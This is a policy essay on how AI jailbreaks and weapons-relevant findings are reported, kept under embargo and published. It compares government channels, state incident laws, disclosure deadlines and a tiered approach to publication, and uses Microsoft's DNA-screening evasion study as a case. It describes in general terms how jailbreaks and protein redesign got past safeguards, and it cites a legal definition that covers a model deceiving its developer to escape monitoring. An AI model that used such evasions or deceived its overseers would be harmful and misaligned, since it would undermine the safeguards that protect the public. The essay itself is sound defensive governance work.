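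By August, Gold Eagle's role was clearer. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a system that takes in AI-generated bug reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Valid reports become cases in CERT/CC's VINCE platform, which CISA also uses. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

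Anyone can report a software flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CISA's own programme accepts anonymous reports. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* says that after 17 November 2026 CISA will accept reports only through a new platform, VINCE-NT, while CERT/CC keeps VINCE. Someone who finds a jailbreak could try either channel, but neither commits to accepting the report or to passing a biological finding to the health department.

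Section 3 of the order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The government could discover a dangerous capability this way, but only in a model whose developer takes part. The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

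### Promises and state laws

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to share its new safeguards so the government can test them, and to take part in the section 2(d) clearinghouse.

This commitment is useful because it isn't limited to software bugs. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and which officials are appropriate, and it gives no deadline. The government bodies it named as partners in its recent work deal with cybersecurity, science policy, finance, commerce and national security. It didn't name a health agency, which would be the obvious partner for a biological finding.

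State laws create firmer duties, but they mostly apply after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

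SB 53 also provides a way for members of the public to report a critical safety incident, but it defines the term narrowly. The definition covers stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A researcher who gets a chatbot to help with a weapon and stops there has found a flaw before anyone was hurt, so she would normally have no incident to report and would still lack an outside route.

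### Two proposals from the summer of 2026

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for jailbreaks. They would receive each new report, reproduce the jailbreak, and test whether it works on other developers' models. They would then grade it by the range of requests it works on, how long it keeps working in a conversation or task, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it.

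The grade would determine the response. A developer might patch a minor jailbreak, while a severe one could lead to identity checks for users or a shutdown of public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, a step that most of the other jailbreak proposals lack.

A process like this would have helped in June, when the government acted within about a day and explained very little. But Hayum also wants CAISI and the NSA to authorise public disclosure, and he sets no deadline for them. Under CERT/CC's rules, a finder can publish even if everyone else objects, but she could lose that power under the CNAS plan. The agencies could also delay publication for reasons unrelated to safety.

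*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from government and leading AI companies would exchange classified information, starting with biological risks. Rebecca Hersman, who once led the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and now works at the research organisation GovAI, argues that each side has information the other lacks. Companies can see what users ask their models, while intelligence agencies know who is trying to obtain weapons and how.

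Companies would send the center suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. The center would run classified tests, warn companies about threats, and judge whether particular information is safe to release. Hersman wants firewalls that stop the government from using these reports to punish companies, along with legal protection for those that take part in good faith.

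She also explains why companies may stay silent without such protection. Export-control and non-proliferation laws restrict who may receive weapons-related information. A developer that sends a finding to the wrong recipient could face civil or criminal penalties, so it may be legally safer to tell nobody. This legal risk is a serious problem for every channel in this section, and it would remain even if developers were more willing to share.

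Classification could also prevent the engineers who have to repair a flaw from reading the assessment of it. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, whereas a developer's safeguard team may include people from many countries. She suggests writing less classified versions for sharing, which would need to contain enough detail for the repair. Under her plan, companies and government would share in running the center, but she describes no route for an independent finder.

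| Channel | Status | Main subject | Can an outsider report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator | Proposed in 2024 | Dangerous capabilities | Yes, voluntarily |
| Gold Eagle | Operating | Software vulnerabilities | Yes, through VINCE |
| Anthropic's notices to government | Promised in June 2026 | Jailbreaks and misuse of its own models | Only by telling Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Critical safety incidents | Yes |
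| CNAS process | Proposed in June 2026 | Jailbreaks | Probably, though the plan names no route |
| Hersman's fusion center | Proposed in July 2026 | Classified threats, biology first | No route described |

An outside finder with a hazardous biological finding therefore still has no US government channel designed for it. Her best option is usually to report it to the developer. If the developer doesn't reply, she has to work out for herself which official to approach.

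### One intake or two

A channel for weapons-relevant findings could be a restricted branch of a public form that accepts every kind of AI flaw, or a separate system that people report to directly.

The best argument for a single form is that finders often can't classify what they have found. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about developers' own reporting pages. One report may cover both a jailbreak and the dangerous capability it unlocked, so they doubt that two fully separate intakes would be best. They would prefer a common intake with staff who can send each report to the right specialists.

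A US Senate group had suggested a centre that would monitor AI risks in general. O'Brien and colleagues feared that the volume of reports would delay urgent ones, so they prefer a government coordinating team that deals only with dangerous capabilities. Hersman also argues for a specialised body rather than one that does everything.

Fairness is another argument for a common form. A separate system for weapons-relevant findings would probably attract more money, more senior staff and faster replies. A report about a biased hiring tool could go unread, even though the tool is harming people now and the weapon may never exist. With a common form, people reporting either kind of problem would get an acknowledgement and a way to follow their reports. But a common form couldn't ensure equal staffing for the two queues, so fairness is at least as strong an argument for publishing response times.

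The main reason to keep hazardous findings separate from public flaw reports is that they need different defaults. A public flaw report should be easy to copy and reach many recipients, so that more developers can fix the flaw and more users can protect themselves. Copying and distributing a hazardous finding that freely would be dangerous. If both kinds of report shared a database, a wrong setting or a stolen password could expose the weapons material. A classified channel like Hersman's could not share a database with a public website anyway.

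These arguments are compatible because a system can meet both needs, giving finders a single place to start a report and keeping hazardous evidence in separate storage with separate staff. A public form such as FLARE-AI's could include early questions about CBRN content that redirect the finder to the restricted system before she enters any details.

The early questions would miss some hazardous reports, and most of the reports they flagged would be harmless. Suppose a public form receives 10,000 reports a year, 20 of them hazardous. If the questions catch 95% of the hazardous reports and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, the restricted team receives 19 hazardous reports and 499 harmless ones. Fewer than 4% of the team's reports are hazardous, and one hazardous report remains on the public side.

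The total of 518 reports is within the range that O'Brien and colleagues planned for, so the workload seems manageable. But the team would have to return ordinary reports quickly, or hundreds of people would wait needlessly. A person on the public side would also need to check each report before the system forwards it, in case the questions missed a weapons-relevant finding.

### Using the label to bury a finding

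If a "hazardous" label keeps a report out of public view, a developer might misuse the label to hide a finding that is merely embarrassing, such as a simple jailbreak that works on its newest model. Outsiders could not check whether the label was justified without seeing the withheld information.

However, a developer that applies the label is in effect admitting that a safeguard failed badly, which may alarm customers and officials. A developer with a product to protect, as Anthropic had in the Fable 5 dispute, is more likely to underrate a finding than to exaggerate it.

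The danger is greater when the developer can describe the same finding differently to different people. It could tell the finder that her jailbreak is too dangerous to discuss, yet not report it to the government on the grounds that it isn't "significant". A developer that wants to keep a finding secret because it is hazardous should therefore have to notify the relevant agency within a few days. This would discourage developers from falsely calling findings hazardous, though it would also give them another reason to underrate real dangers.

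Governments could also misuse the label. An agency that approved a model's safeguards before release might not want anyone to learn how easily they failed.

A narrow written test would leave fewer excuses for secrecy. The test could be whether a particular prompt or answer would significantly help someone cause mass harm if it became public. Harm to the developer's reputation, share price or position in a lawsuit would not count. The label would apply only to that prompt or answer, not to the whole case. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer and its developer ignored the report for four months, the answer would stay secret, but the label would not cover the delay.

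The test can't settle every case, because experts will disagree about what counts as significant help. Someone outside the developer and the agency should therefore review contested labels. The finder could ask for a review, the label would stay in place until it was finished, and the reviewer could read the evidence on the developer's own systems. Hersman's shared governance would not be enough for this, since companies and government are the two parties most likely to want a finding kept quiet. At least one reviewer should come from neither. (A label that expires unless someone renews it would help too, and Hersman wants a similar rule for classified material.)

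Published counts would show whether the reviews are working. Each developer and agency could report how many findings it labelled hazardous, how many of those labels were challenged, and how many the reviewers removed. If reviewers removed 30 of a company's 60 labels, the company would need to explain why it had applied so many that didn't hold up. If nobody had challenged any of the 60, the counts would reveal little about whether the labels were justified, so reviewers should also check a random sample.

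Publishing frequent counts of hazardous findings could help attackers when the numbers are small. If a company reported one finding this month after reporting none in the previous year, attackers could infer that its newest model probably has a serious weakness. Publishing only yearly totals of repaired flaws would avoid most of this problem, as long as the company also told the reviewers privately how many flaws remained unrepaired.

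## Embargoes, and what may be published after a fix

Once a report has reached the right people, they have to agree how long to keep it secret. People who find software flaws usually set a date when the secrecy ends.

The argument for an embargo depends on four assumptions: a fix is coming, few other people will find the flaw before then, those who know about it will keep it secret, and the fix will remove most of the danger. All four are somewhat less reliable for AI findings, and the last is false for hazardous findings.

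### Whether a fix is coming

A developer can usually block a reported jailbreak of a closed model, sometimes quickly. Anthropic had a classifier for the Fable 5 technique in about three weeks. The fix reaches every user at once, so the embargo doesn't need to allow time for people to install it. By contrast, a patch for client software can take over six months to reach 90% of the machines in a large organisation, according to a finding cited in *SoK*, a preprint on AI and vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

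It can be hard to tell whether a fix works. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, often had to go back and forth with a vendor before they agreed that a bug was gone, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). This was hardest when outsiders couldn't see the code. Outsiders can't see a closed model's classifier either, and a blocked prompt may work again after small changes, so the finder should retest before publishing.

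The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that it normally gave vendors 120 days, but only 30 to 90 if the flaw came from an earlier patch that failed. A developer whose first repair of a jailbreak fails could likewise reasonably get less time for the second.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that people already have. An embargo can still give other defenders time to prepare, but it has to end when they are ready.

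### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose hostile finders arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* a day. The chance that at least one of them has found the flaw within *T* days is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

If *λ* were 0.01 per day, or one hostile finder every 100 days on average, the chance that at least one had found the flaw would be about 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90. This rate is only an illustration, because hostile finders don't report what they find and nobody has measured the real one.

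Older estimates for software were much lower. Lbath and colleagues cite one that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That works out to a *λ* of roughly 0.00016, or a 1.4% chance in 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in their data were rediscovered, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android.

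AI tools have probably raised the rate at which other people find the same flaw by a lot. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store. When the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported it in April 2026, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Ten other reporters in 42 days is about 0.24 a day, not counting anyone who found the flaw but didn't report it. Anand chose this case to make a point, so it isn't evidence of what is typical. But Google's 15-fold rise in duplicate reports suggests a change in the same direction.

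For jailbreaks, the rate of rediscovery must depend heavily on the method. If simple public tricks can be combined into tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks, as in the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, someone else will probably find a similar one soon. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A method that took a specialist several months is more likely to stay secret. When many jailbreaks work, keeping one secret does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can look for another, but it does more to stop people who could only copy a published prompt.

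### What the model leaves out

The model measures time from the finder's report, as if no attacker could already have the flaw. It also assumes that people find the flaw independently of one another. In practice, many people run the same few AI models on the same targets, and a triage worker quoted by Anand describes waves of nearly identical reports arriving within days of each other.

The rate isn't constant either. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of all rediscovery for Chrome and Android happened in the first month. The likely reason is that some flaws are easier to find than others, and people find the easy ones quickly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) supports this with data on Chromium and Firefox suggesting that flaws are easier to find in development versions than in stable ones.

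Mixing easy and hard flaws changes the numbers quite a bit. Suppose half of all flaws have a *λ* of 0.02 and nobody ever rediscovers the other half. The average is still 0.01, but the chance of rediscovery is now 23% at 30 days and 42% at 90. Waiting the extra 60 days adds 19 percentage points of risk, compared with 33 in the simple model. (A new and more capable AI model could push the other way, by turning hard flaws into easy ones overnight.)

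The biggest omission is the effect of publishing. Publishing an unfixed flaw on day 30 raises the chance that attackers can get it from 26% to nearly 100%. A high *λ* is a reason to fix a flaw sooner, but a shorter deadline for publishing helps only if it makes enough vendors work faster.

How many is enough? Suppose vendors use all the time they get. With a 90-day deadline, they all finish on day 90, when the chance of rediscovery is 59%. With a 30-day deadline, a share *p* of them finish on day 30, when it is 26%, and the finder publishes the flaws of the rest. The shorter deadline leaves fewer flaws in hostile hands if

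0.26*p* + (1 − *p*) < 0.59,

so about 55% of vendors have to finish in time. For other rates, the share is e^(−60*λ*). At the old rate of 0.00016, it would be 99%, and a 30-day deadline would have been a bad idea for almost any group of vendors. The case for shorter deadlines depends very heavily on rediscovery having risen.

This comparison understates the harm of a short deadline, since publication informs every attacker while rediscovery may inform only one. It also understates the benefit, because people who hear about an unfixed flaw can sometimes switch the product off.

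### The deadlines that software finders use

Software finders are now shortening their deadlines anyway. CERT/CC's default has been 45 days since 2000, but many others gave vendors 90. From 2021, Project Zero allowed 90 days for the fix and then 30 more for people to install it. (It had tried a flat 90 days the year before, as Willis (2021) recorded.)

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic announced a faster one for software bugs that its models find. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, high- and critical-severity bugs it reports from 1 January 2027 will get 30 days, down from 90, and all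 others will get 45.

| Finder or coordinator | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw, longer if the fix changes a standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 and 30 | Attacks under way, details already public, the vendor wants publication |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw, longer for critical infrastructure and internet protocols |
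| Zero Day Initiative, 2022 | 120 days | 30 to 90 days after a failed patch |
| OpenAI | None by default | May publish if it sees a public interest |

OpenAI's choice is the exception. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company explained that it expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might need more time and closer work with maintainers.

Anthropic says it cut the deadline because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the company as "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", though the press accounts of its post give no figure. Anthropic also argues that models can now help write the fixes.

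The evidence for faster fixes is weaker. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 of them and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. That is far below 55%, although some of the reports were only days old and a shorter deadline may make maintainers hurry.

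Critics worry about the maintainers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that they would eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix its bugs before more serious bugs reported by others. Project Zero delayed the 30-day rule until 2028 partly because of such objections.

Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait after a fix for a different reason. A patch shows attackers where the bug was, so withholding the details for another month protects few people. Anand took 30 minutes to build a working attack from a set of published patches, with help from a language model. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that a criminal group exploited one AI-discovered flaw within four days of its publication. Attacks this fast are not yet the norm. In the same data, from Google,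 attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the usual time from disclosure to attack.

The two organisations also disagree about severity. Project Zero gives every bug the same deadline because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug, "only its impact on users", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The comparison above supports this, since multiplying the harm by ten makes both waiting and publishing ten times worse and leaves the 55% unchanged. Anthropic's approach still makes sense if maintainers can't fix everything and need to know what to fix first.

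A deadline also works only if the finder enforces it. Soon after Anthropic's dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers with overdue serious bugs another 30 days.

Google automatically publishes bounty reports that earned large rewards, but the countdown to publication starts only after Google has fixed the flaw, so the policy puts no pressure on anyone to fix it. Google also leaves out reports from special events that may involve unreleased products.

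All of these rules are for software bugs. Anthropic's 30-day deadline applies to reports it sends to other companies and projects, and generally not to reports it receives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in third-party software. Someone who reports a jailbreak to either company has no published deadline, and if she found it through one of their biology bounties, her NDA may have no end date.

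### Whether the secret will hold

An embargo can fail even if everyone who agreed to it keeps it. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo with several Linux distributions to give them time to prepare patches for a serious flaw. According to The Decoder, other people who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within a day.

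AI services also create a new way for embargoed details to leak. A post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) noted that maintainers now use public chatbots to write fixes and advisories for flaws under embargo. If a chatbot's operator trains on those conversations, the details could make the flaw easier for other users to find. The author raised this as a question and had no example of a leak. Still, anyone who handles a hazardous finding should keep it out of public chatbots and be especially careful not to ask a competitor's model for help with it.

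Jailbreak embargoes have an advantage when the model is closed, because only the developer has to make the repair and the secret can stay among a few people. This advantage shrinks with each extra developer whose model has the flaw. For software patterns that affect many projects, Anthropic's policy is to tell everyone affected and give them what they need before it publishes. This is sensible for transferable jailbreaks too, provided the slowest developer can't extend the embargo forever.

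### When the danger outlasts the fix

The finder of an ordinary bug can delay publication until enough people have installed the patch that publishing does little harm. Waiting does not make it safe to publish correct instructions for a biological weapon that a model has produced, because they remain just as useful after the developer updates its classifier. Nor can anyone recall an open-weight model that would produce them again.

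Anthropic and Project Zero both sometimes allow extra time for flaws that are slow to fix. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for critical infrastructure, and Project Zero has given hardware makers more time, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. But those embargoes were meant to end with full publication, and a longer embargo doesn't help if the dangerous part of the report will be just as dangerous in ten years.

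Keeping the whole report secret forever, as some bounty NDAs seem to require, would hide a lot of material that is much less dangerous than the model's answer.

### Publishing a finding in layers

A finding can be split into five parts: its existence, its severity, the type of failure, the method, and the outputs. Each can have its own publication date, and some can stay private without delaying the rest.

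Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, has announced within about a week of each report which vendor received it, which product it concerns, and when the disclosure deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that the announcement warns companies that build the product into their own, and that Project Zero withholds anything that would materially help someone find the bug. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

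Anthropic's dashboard shows only a hash commitment and its date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. It then adds the severity, but it names the project and the type of bug only when the embargo ends. Project Zero instead publishes the target early but not the severity. Either detail alone is of little use to an attacker, but together they would show where to look for a valuable flaw.

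The same idea works for jailbreaks. Willis argues that the mere existence of software flaws should neither surprise nor alarm anyone, and this is now true of jailbreaks too. Announcing that a developer has had a jailbreak report for 120 days without fixing it would embarrass the developer but give attackers very little information. Attackers would learn much more from an announcement that the report concerns biological weapons, so the subject and severity should stay private until the jailbreak is fixed.

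| Layer | When to publish it for a weapons-related jailbreak | Who loses if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At the deadline without the subject, then in full after the fix | Customers and officials who have to decide whether to trust the model |
| Severity | After the fix | The same people, and developers with better records |
| Type of failure | After every affected developer has had time to fix it | Developers who haven't tested for it, and safety researchers |
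| Method | Rarely, with access for vetted researchers | Researchers who want to test new safeguards against it |
| Outputs | Never, if they are correct and dangerous | Experts who want to check the severity rating |

The type of failure is the hardest layer to judge. Other developers can benefit from learning that a classifier missed something because it checked only part of a conversation, or because someone had chosen the wrong setting, but too precise a description would give away the method. The developer and the finder could ask a skilled tester who hasn't seen the jailbreak to try to rebuild it from the draft, and remove detail if the tester succeeds.

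If the finder withholds the method, other researchers can't reproduce the result, and a developer can claim to have fixed a whole class of jailbreaks when it has blocked only one prompt. For an ordinary jailbreak, such as one that only produces rude poems, the finder has little reason to withhold the method after the fix. A weapons-related jailbreak may still work on an open-weight model or an older system, so it is safer to share the method only with vetted people.

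Withholding the outputs costs much less, since only the few experts who check the severity need them.

Hash commitments can support the layers if the finder makes a separate one for each, with a new random number every time. She can then reveal the severity and the dates, and prove that she hasn't changed them, without revealing the outputs. If she used one random number for all five layers, revealing it would let people test guesses about the layers that were still secret. When Anthropic withdraws a commitment, its dashboard keeps the hash on the list with a mark beside it, so nobody can quietly drop claims that turned out to be wrong.

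### The Paraphrase Project

The best completed example comes from biology, although it didn't involve a chatbot. Companies that make custom DNA use software to check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wondered whether open-source AI tools for designing proteins could rework a toxin so that this software would miss it.

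Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had a first technical report by 27 October 2023. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they generated thousands of variants of a known toxin and tested them with two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, dealing directly with the companies' leaders. Microsoft writes that the variants passed through the existing filters undetected. A summary on Horvitz's website, also titled *The Paraphrase Project*, makes the weaker claim that the tools could not detect them reliably. Neither account claims that every variant would work as a toxin.

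The two scientists then needed help from makers of the screening software. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes such software, asked whom they could safely tell. The team decided they could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, who suggested the CERT approach used in software. The group grew to include four DNA synthesis companies, other makers of screening software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

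They developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection, particularly of the variants most likely to still work. A preprint followed in December 2024. Science published the full paper, Wittmann and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025, 706 days after the first report.

The paper publicly reports that the weakness existed, how well the old software performed, and how much the patches helped. IBBIS holds the sensitive data under tiered access, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material. Much like the layers above, this arrangement makes results public and keeps the most hazardous material behind a gatekeeper. NTI, a security non-profit, has since proposed a similar principle for biological AI tools themselves, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

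Most of the praise comes from the participants, and the fix protects only orders placed with companies that use the updated software. One outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that the team had recognised the problem early, but thought it would be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has created yet. Tiered access also depends on the gatekeeper, IBBIS, which had a co-author on the paper. It therefore knows the material well, but someone whose request it refused might want to appeal to a more independent body.

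### What would carry over to a chatbot

Several of the project's practices would also work for a jailbreak. The finders first told the people who could fix the flaw, and the team tested the patched software and showed that the fix worked. The team also published results that people could judge without having the dangerous data. For a chatbot, the developer could rerun the finder's prompts and report how many still worked.

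The rule about whom to tell would need to change for jailbreaks, because almost anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot, while few people could repeat the protein experiment in a few hours. A jailbreak should be disclosed only to people who can help fix the flaw or protect others from it.

The project's timing is also a poor guide for other embargoes. Almost two years of near-silence was tolerable because the companies were cooperating and the patches took work. Microsoft could also reach the companies' chief executives. An independent researcher usually can't, and she needs a deadline because she may have no other way to make a developer respond.

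Tiered access suits prompts that got past a safeguard better than the answers they produced. The prompts are useful for training classifiers, just as the protein variants were useful test data for anyone improving the screening software. A chatbot's answer about a weapon has much less research value, and deleting it is safest unless an expert still has to assess it.

For open-weight models, the most useful lesson is that a fix can be made outside the model. Nobody could recall the open-source design tools, so the team patched the checks on DNA orders, which an attacker would have to pass after using the tools. If an open-weight chatbot turns out to help with a weapon, the finder could likewise warn the companies that sell what an attacker would need, and publish once they had improved their checks. If an attacker doesn't have to buy anything from those companies, the checks wouldn't help,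 and there may be no safe date for publishing much beyond the fact that the problem exists.
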